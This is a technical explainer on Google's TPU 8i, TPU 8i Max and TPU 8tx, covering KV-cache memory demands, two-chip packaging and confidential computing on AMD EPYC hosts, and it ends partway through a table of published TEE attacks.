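The GPU in this test has much less memory than a TPU 8i. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 60 GB in 16-bit numbers, so the model and all 20 caches would fit in TPU 8i's 288 GB. The result shows how a server behaves when caches outgrow its memory, but a newer chip would run out of memory only with more agents, longer contexts or a larger model.

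Memory bandwidth matters even when everything fits in memory. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, *MosaicKV* found that attention took 84.7% of the time between tokens at 128,000 tokens of context and 97.9% at a million. The caches for eight simultaneous requests need 128 GB at the shorter length and 1 TB, or 64 times the size of the model, at the longer one.

### What software can save

Developers can shrink the cache, read less of it, move it elsewhere or shorten the context.

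Cache compression usually stores each key and value in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four would cut the example cache from 164 to 82 GB and halve the time to read it. Hart (2026), in *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs*, reports that TurboQuant makes caches six times smaller without harming the model. If that is relative to 16-bit values, the usual starting point, the example's eight-bit cache would shrink to a third of its size, or about 55 GB. Compressed values are approximate, so they can change the model's output. *VeriCache* (2026) describes one attempt to get exact output from a compressed cache.

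Model designers can make larger savings by changing attention itself:

- **Sliding-window attention** looks only at the most recent tokens, so a layer can discard older keys and values.
- **Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. It needs no more memory for a million tokens than for a thousand, but the summary can lose details.
- **Sparse attention** selects a small part of the cache for each new token. This reduces reading and arithmetic, but the chip may later need any of the tokens it skipped, so the full cache still has to be stored somewhere.

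Many models are hybrids that use full attention in only some layers. If 20 of the example's 80 layers used full attention and the rest used a small fixed amount of memory, the cache would shrink to about 41 GB.

The amount of cache a server must load depends heavily on the model's design. Wu and colleagues calculated this amount per quadrillion operations when an agent adds 429 tokens to a context of 16,000 to 64,000. It was 117 to 267 GB for Qwen2.5-32B, an older model with a 16-bit cache, and about 5 GB for DeepSeek-V3, which stores its cache in a compact eight-bit form. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed more, 13 to 36 GB, because its sparse attention reduces the arithmetic, so loading makes up a larger share of the work. A more efficient model can therefore make a server more dependent on memory and storage.

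Offloading moves caches from HBM to the host's memory or SSDs. Google supports this on TPUs with a software library that moves caches between HBM, host memory and shared storage, as described in InfoQ's *Google Open-Sources TPU Sync for KV Cache and Weight Transfer on TPUs* (2026). Google Cloud also listed a dedicated storage system for KV caches in April. But loading from SSDs is slow. At the 2 to 5 GB/s that Jaiswal and colleagues give, the example's 164 GB would take 33 to 82 seconds. That is acceptable for an agent waiting for a tool, but not for one that needs the whole cache for every token. *KVDrive* (2026) found that such transfers dominate the running time of existing systems with long contexts or large batches.

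Better timing can hide much of the delay. Jaiswal and colleagues predicted when each tool would finish and moved the agent's cache from the SSD to host memory just before then. The share of requests that had to wait for the SSD fell from 45–76% to under 10%. For the slowest 5% of requests, the time to the first token fell by up to 49% compared with ordinary offloading. Wu and colleagues instead used idle network connections to load caches and nearly doubled the number of requests their system could serve.

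Yu (2026), in *KVMem*, combined offloading with selective reading. The system kept up to a million tokens of an agent's history on a laptop with a 24 GB GPU and produced about 50 tokens per second with a 27-billion-weight model. That speed is close to the limit calculated above for a full million-token cache on TPU 8i, but the laptop did less work per token because it selected the parts of the history that seemed relevant and never gave the model more than its normal window of 256,000 tokens.

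Shortening the context saves every kind of memory. In *CliffCompaction*, Dettmers (2026) cut the cost of coding agents by up to 50% by dropping or truncating old material. The agents did as well or better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Dividing a task among agents can also help, although more agents usually means more caches. In the one system that *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) measured, dividing the task limited the size of the largest cache because each agent received a condensed version of earlier work instead of the full history.

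Some of these savings multiply. Storing the example's cache at four bits per value and using full attention in only a quarter of the layers would shrink it from 164 GB to about 20 GB. This eightfold saving is larger than the gain from doubling a chip's memory, and it weakens the case for special hardware when a model already has a small cache. But compression can reduce accuracy, and a hybrid design requires a model trained for it. Extra bandwidth speeds up existing models without changing their output, and it still helps after software has shrunk the cache. Google has not published the size of Gemini's cache, so it is unclear how much Gemini would benefit.

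## What changes when two TPU 8i chips share a package?

TPU 8i Max can read a long KV cache in half the time one TPU 8i takes, but so can two separate TPU 8i chips that split the cache. Any advantage of the package itself must come from the connection between its two chips or from fitting more chips into a rack.

Google Cloud promises that TPU 8i Max will have double the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. Tom's Hardware calculated the first three totals in the table from that promise.

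| Per package, unless noted | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max | Basis for TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (petaflops) | 10.1 | About 20.2 | Derived |
| SRAM | 384 MB | 768 MB | Derived |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | About 17.2 TB/s | Derived |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 576 GB if each chip keeps all its memory | Derived |
| Peak operations per byte of HBM bandwidth | 1,170 | 1,170 | Derived |
| Link between the two chips | None | Not disclosed | – |
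| Links to the rest of the pod | 19.2 Tb/s | Not disclosed | – |
| Power | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – |
| Host CPU | Axion | Not disclosed | – |
| Pod network | Boardfly | Not disclosed | – |
| Chips in the largest pod | 1,152 | Not disclosed | – |

Google's promise does not cover the links to the rest of the pod. If a TPU 8i Max package has the same external links as a single TPU 8i, each of its two chips gets half the network bandwidth of a single TPU 8i. That would hurt the performance of mixture-of-experts models, which constantly send tokens between chips. Keeping the bandwidth per chip unchanged would require twice as many links per package or links twice as fast.

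### How much memory does the package hold?

Google has promised double the HBM bandwidth, but that doesn't confirm Dotson's report that capacity also doubles. Both depend on the number of HBM stacks, but bandwidth also depends on the speed of each stack, and capacity on how much each stack holds.

The 576 GB in the table assumes sixteen stacks of 36 GB, eight from each chip. Ironwood's stacks hold only 24 GB each, and sixteen of them would give 384 GB. Bandwidth would still double if these smaller stacks ran at TPU 8i's speed. Google might have a reason to use them, since TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) quotes a commentator who describes a memory shortage. But 576 GB is more likely, because Google is reusing an existing chip and selling the system for very long contexts.

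The difference matters for the example model from the previous section, which has 50 GB of weights and a 164 GB cache for each million-token conversation. A single TPU 8i has room for one such conversation. A package with 384 GB could barely fit two, and one with 576 GB could fit three.

Tom's Hardware suggests that doubling the bandwidth this way may let Google delay moving to HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. However, each package needs twice as many memory stacks.

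### The same totals as two separate chips

At 17.2 TB/s, reading the 164 GB cache once takes about 9.5 milliseconds, down from 19. Reading the weights too brings the minimum time per token to 12.4 milliseconds, so the conversation's maximum speed rises from 40 to 80 tokens per second.

These figures assume each chip holds half the cache and both read at once. The example model has eight KV heads, so software could put four on each chip. If the whole cache were in one chip's memory, reading it would still take 19 milliseconds, because the second chip's memory bandwidth would go unused.

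Two separate TPU 8i chips could divide the model in the same way, with the same 9.5-millisecond pass and 80-token limit. They could also fit three conversations in memory if they shared one copy of the weights.

TPU 8i Max doubles both the arithmetic throughput and the memory bandwidth of TPU 8i, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode on both.

The extra SRAM makes little difference to a cache this large. The package's 768 MB would hold about 4,700 tokens of the example cache, less than half a percent of a million tokens. Each chip still has only 384 MB beside its own matrix units.

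### How chips in a package connect

Each TPU 8i, which Google calls one chip, already contains several pieces of silicon, or *dies*. Gupta and Mugazambi describe two TensorCores, the units that contain the matrix arrays, on "core dies" and the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) on another die. A block diagram that ServeTheHome saw at Hot Chips also shows the compute dies beside a separate input/output die. TPU 8i Max puts two of these multi-die chips in one package.

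Chipmakers divide processors into multiple dies partly because lithography machines can print only a limited area at once. Google adopted multiple compute dies with Ironwood to get past that limit, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Smaller dies also waste less silicon, since a manufacturing defect ruins only the die it falls on.

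Connections between a package and a circuit board are relatively large, so only a limited number fit. To move enough data through them, a chip uses circuits called SerDes, short for serialiser/deserialiser, which send bits one after another at very high speed. A package diagram that Google (2025) presented at Hot Chips shows Ironwood with a separate SerDes die and six groups of eight lanes, each running at 112 gigabits per second.

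Inside a package, engineers can place dies a few millimetres apart and join them with much finer wiring, often on a thin layer of silicon underneath. Thousands of short wires can then carry data side by side, so the connection can be faster even if each wire runs more slowly.

Sending data farther takes more energy because a driver circuit has to charge a wire to change its voltage, and a longer wire takes more charge. Long wires also weaken and blur the signal, so the circuits at each end have to restore it and correct errors, which takes power and time. The distance itself adds very little delay, since a signal crosses 30 centimetres of circuit board in about two nanoseconds.

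Google has not said which kind of wiring connects the two chips in TPU 8i Max. The wiring could be the same links the chips use across a board, in which case sharing a package would improve speed only slightly.

Ironwood is the closest precedent. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* says that the link between the chip's two compute dies is six times as fast as a "1D" link between chips. One link between chips carries 200 GB/s, counting both directions, and the two links along one dimension of the torus carry 400 GB/s together. The link between the dies therefore carries 1.2 TB/s if "1D" refers to one link, or 2.4 TB/s if it refers to both.

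Either speed is well below the 3.7 TB/s at which each Ironwood die can read its own HBM. If the link in TPU 8i Max is also slower than local memory, a chip will take longer to read from its neighbour's HBM than from its own. It would then be best for software to leave each half of the cache where it is and exchange only the results.

### What a faster link could save

When two chips split every layer of a model, they usually have to add their results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the rest of the layer. The example model has 80 layers, so it needs 160 of these sums for each token.

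Each sum involves little data. With 64 query heads of 128 numbers each, the chips exchange 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Even Ironwood's external link, at 100 GB/s in each direction, could carry that in 0.16 microseconds. As with other small collectives, the delay in starting the exchange matters more than bandwidth.

Google has not published how long each sum takes, either between separate packages or inside one. If each took 5 microseconds between packages and 2 microseconds inside one, the total per token would be 0.8 milliseconds and 0.32 milliseconds, respectively.

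| Context | Reading memory, per token | Total with separate chips | Total in one package | Increase in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2.9 ms | 3.7 ms | 3.2 ms | 15% |
| A million tokens | 12.4 ms | 13.2 ms | 12.8 ms | 4% |

Google sells the system for long contexts, but the package helps less with the million-token conversation because most of the time goes to reading the cache, which the link doesn't speed up. Larger savings per sum would raise both percentages, but even if the sums took no time, that conversation would speed up by only about 6%.

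Prefill can benefit more, because the chips process many tokens at once and exchange results for all of them. For a new prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 160 sums would require each chip to send about 26 GB. That would take 0.26 seconds over one of Ironwood's external links and 0.04 seconds over a link six times as fast. The arithmetic for the 100 billion weights would take about 0.1 seconds at TPU 8i Max's peak speed, which is less than the communication time over the slower link. The actual gain would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because TPU 8i has twice Ironwood's total link bandwidth and software can overlap communication with arithmetic.

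### One device or several?

A package would be simplest to program if it appeared to software as one processor with one large memory. Google used this approach in TPU v4 and v5p, which presented two cores as a single unit called a MegaCore. With Ironwood, Google went back to separate devices. JAX lists each chip as two devices with separate memories, so a four-chip machine appears to have eight.

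Google has not disclosed how TPU 8i Max appears to software. If Google treats each TensorCore as a device, as it does on Ironwood, one package would appear as four devices. The programmer or the compiler would still have to decide where to put each part of the model.

Large models already need this kind of division, and Google's compiler automates much of it. Gupta and Mugazambi say the compiler also handles the details of Boardfly and the CAE. Putting two chips in a package could still make it simpler to decide where to put the model's parts, because software could keep the two parts that communicate most on neighbouring chips. It could also let a model that needs two chips run in a single package, without using the pod network.

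### Fewer hops for medium-sized models

A TPU 8i board holds four chips, so a model split across eight chips needs two boards, and a message between chips on different boards can take three hops.

If Google replaced each TPU 8i on the board with a TPU 8i Max, all eight chips would fit on one board. A message between packages would take one hop on the board, plus perhaps a short crossing between the two chips in a package. This would suit the example model, with one KV head on each chip. Reading the million-token cache would be no faster than on eight separate TPU 8i chips, but the chips would spend less time exchanging results.

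Very large models might not get the same benefit. In a pod with Boardfly's three levels, the longest route would still cross boards, cables and an optical link, so it could remain at seven hops. Google has not said whether TPU 8i Max uses Boardfly. It also has not said whether a pod would hold 1,152 packages, which would double the number of chips, or 1,152 chips in 576 packages.

### More computing power per square foot

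Google Cloud says TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint, giving data centres more computing power per square foot and per watt. Computing power per square foot doubles if a rack holds as many packages as before and each package has twice the computing power.

A data centre gets the full benefit of denser racks only if it can power and cool them. Google has not published the power use of TPU 8i, but Ironwood's can serve as a rough guide. XPU.pub estimates that an Ironwood chip needs about 1 kilowatt, based on Google's figure of nearly 10 megawatts for a full pod. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips in 300 racks, or 32 per rack. At 1 kilowatt per chip, a rack of 32 would need about 32 kilowatts, and a rack of 64 would need about 64.

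A data centre with 10 megawatts for its chips could run 10,000 of them, whether each rack held 32 or 64. It would need 313 racks with 32 chips each, or 157 with 64. The denser racks would free up floor space, but running more chips would still require more electricity. Density is therefore most useful where floor space runs out before power does. It can also bring more chips within reach of short copper cables.

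heise online reports that the eighth generation needs water cooling. Carrying away 32 kilowatts while the water warms by 10 °C takes about 46 litres per minute, and 64 kilowatts takes about 92. An operator could instead let the water warm by 20 °C, but the chips would probably run hotter. ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips says that wear roughly doubles for every 10 to 15 °C increase in operating temperature.

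### More computing power per watt

Fitting more chips into a rack doesn't by itself improve performance per watt, because the ratio stays the same if performance and power both double. To improve it, TPU 8i Max would have to deliver twice the performance of TPU 8i for less than twice the power. For example, if one chip used 1,000 watts and the two-chip package used 1,900, performance per watt would rise by about 5%.

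Shorter links could provide some of that saving. Suppose a link across a board uses 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, which is a plausible figure. TPU 8i's links would then use 96 watts at their full 19.2 terabits per second. The package replaces only some of those links, so the saving is likely to be a few percent of the chip's total power, which is about a kilowatt.

Sharing each host among more chips could save a similar amount. TPU 8i has one Axion CPU for every two chips, according to ServeTheHome, while Ironwood has one host for every four. If a host used 300 watts and Google went from two chips per host to four, the power per chip, including its share of the host, would fall from 1,150 to 1,075 watts. Performance per watt would rise by 7% if the host could keep up. It might not with AI agents, whose caches may move in and out of the host's memory while the agents wait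 for tools.

Google could also save power by running the chips at a lower clock speed and voltage. This would reduce peak arithmetic speed, which Google has promised to double, but it wouldn't necessarily slow decode, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle during that phase. Google might therefore lower the clock speed only while memory is the bottleneck. TPU 8i could do the same, though, so this saving wouldn't depend on putting two chips in one package.

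Google has not said what it is comparing TPU 8i Max with, or whether its efficiency claim covers only the chips or the whole data centre. Google says that TPU 8i already delivers up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, so TPU 8i Max could easily beat Ironwood without being more efficient than TPU 8i. To show that the package improves efficiency, Google would have to run the same model at the same speed per user on TPU 8i Max and on pairs of separate TPU 8i chips, and measure the power of each complete system.

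## How does TPU 8tx protect data in use, and why does it need an AMD processor?

TPU 8tx runs the customer's software in a virtual machine whose memory the AMD host processor encrypts. The host checks that the TPUs are genuine and correctly configured, then extends this protection to them. TPU 8tx needs a host that can do this, and Google's Axion processor apparently can't. Google has not said whether the TPU encrypts its own memory, which holds the model's weights and the KV cache most of the time.

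Computing directly on encrypted data is far too slow for a large language model. The processor therefore has to decrypt the data first, which leaves it readable in memory.

In a cloud, that memory is in someone else's machine. Cloud providers usually divide each server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that divides the server, called a *hypervisor*, can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder, can read that memory too.

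Confidential computing runs the customer's program and data in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware blocks the hypervisor from accessing. The customer also needs *attestation*, a signed report that proves what the hardware is and what software it is running. Without attestation, an operator could start an unprotected machine, call it a TEE and ask the customer for the keys to the data.

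### Three parties, two secrets

Suppose a bank licenses a language model from a developer to review loan applications and rents TPU 8tx from Google to run it. The bank owns the data, the developer owns the model, and Google operates the machine.

The bank has to keep its customers' records secret from both the model's developer and Google. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying. Google has no secrets of its own in this computation, but it has to convince the bank and the developer that its staff can't read theirs.

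Without a TEE, one of the three has to trust another. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the bank must send it the records, and if the bank runs the model, the developer must hand over the weights. Moving everything to an ordinary cloud server exposes both the records and the weights to the operator. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Mark Lohmeyer of Google Cloud as saying that companies need their data and intellectual property to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". According to EconoTimes, Google says requests from highly regulated customers helped drive the design.

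The program inside the TEE handles both secrets in readable form, so the bank and the developer have to agree on it in advance. The program must not send records to the developer or let the bank log in and copy the weights. Google already sells a service for this, Confidential Space, which lets several parties combine data without showing it to one another. Google has not said whether the service will work with TPU 8tx.

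### Starting the virtual machine

Google has not published the steps TPU 8tx follows. In the sequence below, the host's steps come from AMD's documentation, and the rest are the usual steps for confidential computing with an accelerator.

AMD calls its technology Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The current version, SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), has been available since the third generation of EPYC processors. In press reports, AMD's statements about TPU 8tx mention only SEV in general, but the version is probably SEV-SNP because AMD's method of extending protection to accelerators depends on it. EconoTimes notes that a cloud provider has to switch such features on.

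The first step is a *measured start-up*. Google's hypervisor loads the bank's virtual machine into memory, one page (usually four kilobytes) at a time. A small security processor inside the EPYC chip computes a 384-bit hash of the pages. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so the hypervisor could still load altered software, but the alteration would be detectable.

The hash covers only what is in memory at launch, typically the virtual machine's firmware. The firmware then has to check the operating system, which has to check the program that runs the model. If any of these checks is missing, someone could change the software loaded after that point without changing the hash.

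The security processor also creates an encryption key for the virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The EPYC chip then encrypts the virtual machine's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The bank's program runs normally, but a hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only scrambled data.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from overwriting that memory. The hypervisor could save an encrypted page and restore it later, making the bank's program use an old account balance. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and the address where it belongs. The processor checks the table and blocks writes from anything other than the page's owner.

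### Attestation and the release of keys

At this point the virtual machine is running but holds no secrets. The bank's records and the developer's weights are in storage, encrypted with separate keys. Each owner keeps its key on a server that it controls, and each checks the virtual machine before releasing it. With AMD's system, the bank's check could work like this:

1. The bank's key server sends the virtual machine a random number that it has never used before.
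2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it.
3. The virtual machine asks the security processor for a report and supplies a hash of the random number and the public key to go into it.
4. The security processor adds the start-up hash, the version of its own firmware and the virtual machine's security settings. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
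5. The key server verifies that the signature leads back to AMD's root certificate. It also checks that the start-up hash is the expected one, the firmware is recent and debugging access is off.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key for the bank's records with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The random number prevents Google, or an intruder, from replaying an old report. Including the public key ties the report to one virtual machine, so nobody can obtain the key by passing off a genuine machine's report as their own. The developer follows the same steps with its own key server, and neither company ever holds the other's key.

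This attestation report describes the EPYC host and its software, so the TPUs need a separate check. According to AMD's account in TechRadar, the system checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration. Google has not said who signs the TPU's certificate, though it is the obvious candidate because it designed the chip. It also has not said whether customers can inspect the TPU's report, or where they would find the correct values to compare it with.

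If a model needs more TPUs than one host controls, each host would have its own virtual machine, and each would have to pass the check before receiving keys or data. Google has not disclosed how many TPUs share a host in TPU 8tx.

### Sending data to the TPU

SEV-SNP was at first a problem for accelerators because it keeps devices, as well as the hypervisor, out of a virtual machine's private memory. To use an accelerator, a program had to encrypt the data in software and spend extra time copying it to a shared, unprotected part of memory. The accelerator then fetched the data from there and decrypted it.

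The fifth generation of EPYC added a direct route, which AMD calls Trusted I/O. It relies on industry standards for PCI Express (PCIe), the usual connection between a processor and its accelerators. The device first proves its identity and reports its firmware with a signed certificate. The processor and the device then agree on keys and encrypt the link between them. Once the virtual machine has accepted the device, the device's security settings are locked, and if the hypervisor tries to change them, the device leaves the protected state. The device can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly only after these steps are complete.

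In AMD's account of TPU 8tx, the host checks each TPU before giving it direct access to protected memory, which closely matches this design. But the press reports don't mention Trusted I/O by name, and Google has not said which standards the TPU supports. If TPU 8tx does use this design, the circuits needed on the TPU side are either in the TPU 8t chip, which Google introduced in April without advertising such a feature, or in another chip between the TPU and the host.

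Google did not say how the host connects to the TPUs when it presented the eighth generation. xpu.pub guessed that the link was PCIe, and TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, now reports that TPU 8t has a PCIe 5.0 interface with 16 lanes. Such a link carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so if the developer's model has 100 billion weights in FP4, as in the earlier examples, loading its 50 GB takes about 0.8 seconds.

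### Is the TPU's own memory encrypted?

AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate data are encrypted in host memory and in transit, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. Google says the data stays "protected and isolated even while in active use". Dotson describes a secure enclave built into the hardware. None of these statements says that the TPU encrypts its HBM.

| Where the data is | Protection described | Not disclosed |
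|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encryption | Version of SEV |
| Link between host and TPU | Encryption | Standard used |
| TPU and its HBM | Hardware isolation | Whether HBM is encrypted |
| Links between TPUs | None specifically | Whether they are encrypted or isolated |

Isolation means that the hardware refuses requests from anyone but the rightful user. Encryption scrambles the contents, so that even someone who bypasses the hardware's controls, for example by attaching a probe to the memory, can't use them. AMD refers to encryption in the host but isolation in the TPU, which suggests that the TPU's HBM is isolated but not encrypted. That would not be unusual, since Nvidia's H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its HBM in confidential mode. It relies on the HBM being inside the chip package, where it is much harder to reach than memory modules on a circuit board.

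The answer matters because the TPU works mostly from data in HBM. Suppose the bank sends a 10,000-token application and the model writes a 500-token assessment. At four bytes per token, the application is about 40 kilobytes when it crosses the link from the host. To write the assessment, the TPU reads the 50 GB of weights once per token, or 25 terabytes in all. The HBM also holds the KV cache, which contains information derived from the customer's records and takes up about 1.6 GB for this application in the earlier example model.

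Physical access is a greater concern when customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres. According to TechRadar, Lohmeyer told INSIDE that the protection reduces the risk of staff with physical access to the machines reaching sensitive data, even when another company runs the building. The developer in the example might then have to trust hardware in a building the bank controls. Isolation would still block the bank's software, but encrypted HBM would better protect the developer against someone with the tools and time to attack the hardware.

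It is also unclear whether data is protected on the links between TPUs. The Boardfly network, which Tom's Hardware lists for TPU 8tx, carries intermediate results between chips over cables and fibres outside the package. According to EconoTimes's summary, AMD claims to protect data in host memory and data moving between the CPU and accelerator, but the summary doesn't mention traffic between accelerators. A model small enough to fit on one chip would not need to send data over these links.

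### Returning the answer

The TPU sends the finished tokens back to the virtual machine over the encrypted link. The virtual machine turns them into text, encrypts the text with a key that it shares only with the bank, and passes it to Google's network. Google can still see when the bank sends requests and roughly how long they are.

When the work ends, the security processor discards the virtual machine's memory key, which makes anything left in host memory unreadable. If the HBM isn't encrypted, the system must erase it before another customer uses the same TPU. Google has not described how it does this.

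A TEE also can't hide what the model's answers reveal. TechRadar reports that Google recommends TPU 8tx for *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. A bank could do this with the licensed model's answers without seeing the weights, so the model's developer would have to forbid it in the contract or limit the number of requests.

Williams (2026), in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, points out that a South African bank using TPU 8tx would still have to meet the conditions of the country's data protection law for sending personal information abroad, however well the hardware protected it. The data would have to leave the country because Google has no TPUs in its African cloud regions, and the nearest are in the Netherlands, Chile and Japan.

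### Why Google replaced Axion

Google used x86 hosts for its TPUs until this generation, according to ServeTheHome. In April, Vahdat said the move to Axion let Google optimise the whole system, because it designed both the host and the TPU. Seven months later, Google announced a system with the same TPU silicon and an x86 host, and it has not said why.

TPU 8tx most likely needs an AMD processor because Google's own Axion processor lacks the necessary hardware. TechRadar found that every machine on Google's list of Confidential VMs, its virtual machines that protect data in use, uses AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent, TDX, and that the list includes no Axion machines. According to the same documentation, customers can't yet attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, so Google will have to add this support before TPU 8tx goes on sale.

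Arm's designs also suggest why TPU 8tx needs an AMD processor. Arm announced its counterpart to SEV-SNP, the Confidential Compute Architecture, in 2021. It places a virtual machine in a protected area called a *realm*, and the processor checks every memory access against a table to keep the hypervisor out. This requires the Realm Management Extension, an addition to the processor core. Axion, as Google introduced it in 2024, uses Arm's Neoverse V2 core, which doesn't have the extension. Arm added it in the next core of that series, Neoverse V3.

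The obstacle is therefore the age of the core, and a later Axion could provide confidential computing if Google built it on a newer core. Google has long fitted its servers with its own security chip, Titan, which checks firmware at start-up, so it would be too broad to say that Axion servers have no *root of trust*, the component on which other security checks depend. Titan can help Google establish that a server is sound, but it doesn't encrypt each customer's memory with a separate key or keep the hypervisor out of that memory.

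TechRadar emphasises experience instead. AMD says that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of its security processor in depth, and Google's confidential virtual machines and several services built on them already use SEV. AIwire's *AMD Expands Confidential Computing Presence on Google Cloud* (2022) carries AMD's announcement that it was extending SEV to more of Google's virtual machines with third-generation EPYC processors. Google also knew the processor in TPU 8tx well, since AMD (2025) announced in April that two other families of Google's virtual machines were using fifth-generation EPYC. This record would make EPYC quicker to approve than a new Axion, but it would have been a deciding factor only if Axion could also do the job.

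Neither explanation accounts for the choice of AMD over Intel. TPU 8tx needs a host with confidential computing, and AMD was one of at least two possible suppliers. Intel's TDX is also on Google's list, and Intel has its own method of extending protection to accelerators. Price, supply and the existing reviews may all have influenced the choice.

According to ServeTheHome, as reported by TechRadar, Google chose fifth-generation EPYC over AMD's newer processor, Venice, partly because Venice would not move data to the TPU any faster. Venice has a sixth-generation PCIe interface, but TPU 8t has a fifth-generation one. ServeTheHome also links the choice to Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027.

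Using an outside supplier's processor also makes the host's attestation less dependent on Google. With Axion, Google would design both the host and the TPU, operate the machine, and sign the report that it could not look inside. With EPYC, the bank can check the host's report against AMD's certificate, and Google could not forge that report without AMD's keys or a flaw in AMD's processor. The bank still has to rely on Google for the TPU.

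### What else changes with an x86 host

Arm and x86 processors use different instruction sets, so a program compiled for one doesn't run directly on the other. This affects the host's software: the operating system, the code that turns text into tokens, the data loaders and the server that schedules requests. The model runs on the TPU, and Google's compiler produces the same kind of TPU code whichever host is attached.

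An x86 host will be easier for many companies to use. Gibson's report of the announcement lists x86 software compatibility among the system's benefits. Most common AI software is available for both kinds of processor, but a bank may have older programs for reading its records, or commercial libraries that exist only for x86. On an x86 host, it can run these alongside the model without recompiling or replacing them.

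A customer that has already prepared its software for TPU 8t or TPU 8i needs an x86 version of any code compiled for Axion, and has to test the software again. Confidential computing adds to this work because every new version has a new hash. The bank and the developer both have to approve that hash before their key servers will accept it.

The new host may also affect how data reaches the TPU. TPU 8t's direct route from storage bypasses the host, but in the example the records and weights arrive encrypted, and the virtual machine on the host holds the keys. Either the data must pass through the host, or the TPU must receive the keys and decrypt the data itself. Google has not said whether TPU 8tx keeps the direct route. Losing that route would matter little for inference once the weights are in HBM, but it could slow training, which continually reads new data.

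Google also gives up some control over its costs, since it has to buy the processor from AMD. EconoTimes reports that AMD has not disclosed the value of the arrangement.

### The earlier service: Private AI Compute

TPU 8tx follows an earlier attempt by Google to keep itself from seeing the data that its TPUs process. In November 2025, the company introduced Private AI Compute, which lets phones send personal data to Gemini models in Google's cloud. Google first used it on its Pixel phones to improve an assistant that suggests relevant information and to summarize voice recordings in more languages.

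The service follows much the same steps as the bank's request. The phone checks an attestation from Google's servers and sets up an encrypted connection before it sends anything. The request then passes through services in TEEs on AMD processors to model servers with TPUs. Google says that nobody else, including its own staff, can read the data, and that the system discards it when the request is complete. Independent relays also hide the phone's internet address, so an attacker can't easily single out one person's requests. A bank renting its own machine has less use for these relays because Google already knows who the bank is.

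TPU 8tx differs from Private AI Compute mainly in who owns the model and software. In Private AI Compute, Google supplies both, along with the hardware, and the phone's owner supplies only the data, so the weights don't need to be hidden from Google. TPU 8tx has to protect an outside developer's weights as well as data, and run software that Google didn't write. According to Williams, customers will also be able to fine-tune private models on it, which produces new weights that may contain traces of the training data.

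Gibson reports that AMD describes TPU 8tx as the first *cloud* TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Customers can rent and program a cloud TPU, which the older service, Private AI Compute, doesn't let them do. Google described the TPU servers in that service as "hardened", meaning that it had restricted access to them and what they could run, but the TEEs it described were on the AMD processors. If TPU 8tx extends the TEE to the TPU itself, it adds a protection that Google didn't describe for the older service.

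Google released a technical description of its Private AI Compute service and had the security company NCC Group examine the design. But it has not published key security details about TPU 8tx, as TechRadar notes.

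## How far can customers rely on hardware isolation?

Hardware isolation can keep a customer's data from other users of the cloud and from most of the operator's staff, if the firmware is current. It is much weaker against anyone who can open the server. Since October 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in AMD's and Intel's processors, and several of their attacks worked on the EPYC generation that TPU 8tx uses. TPU 8tx is not yet on sale, so outside researchers have not been able to test the system itself.

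### Which attackers should the hardware stop?

A *threat model* lists the attackers that a system should withstand. In AMD's model for SEV-SNP, the protection that TPU 8tx's host probably uses, all software outside the customer's virtual machine may be hostile. The model covers other customers on the same server, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, and a dishonest administrator. It also covers the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

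The model leaves out many physical attacks, such as attaching equipment to the memory modules. It also leaves out many *side channels*, which reveal data indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes. AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to one study of side channels, classes every technique in the study as known and out of scope. AMD advises developers to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secret data. Developers of encryption software routinely do this, but doing so is hard throughout a program that reviews loan applications, where even the length of the answer depends on the applicant.

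### Three published attacks

The table summarises three attacks that researchers demonstrated in laboratories. The security news site The Hacker News reported on TEE.fail in 2025 and on Mior and Skyfall in 2026, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. Mior and Skyfall became public in the same week as TPU 8tx.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Products | Manufacturers' reply |
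|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Encryption keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX; indirectly, Nvidia's confidential GPUs | AMD and Intel: out of scope |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Power to read and change a virtual machine's memory; false attestation reports | Fifth-generation EPYC; third and fourth possibly affected | AMD: security firmware dated August, platform firmware due in December |
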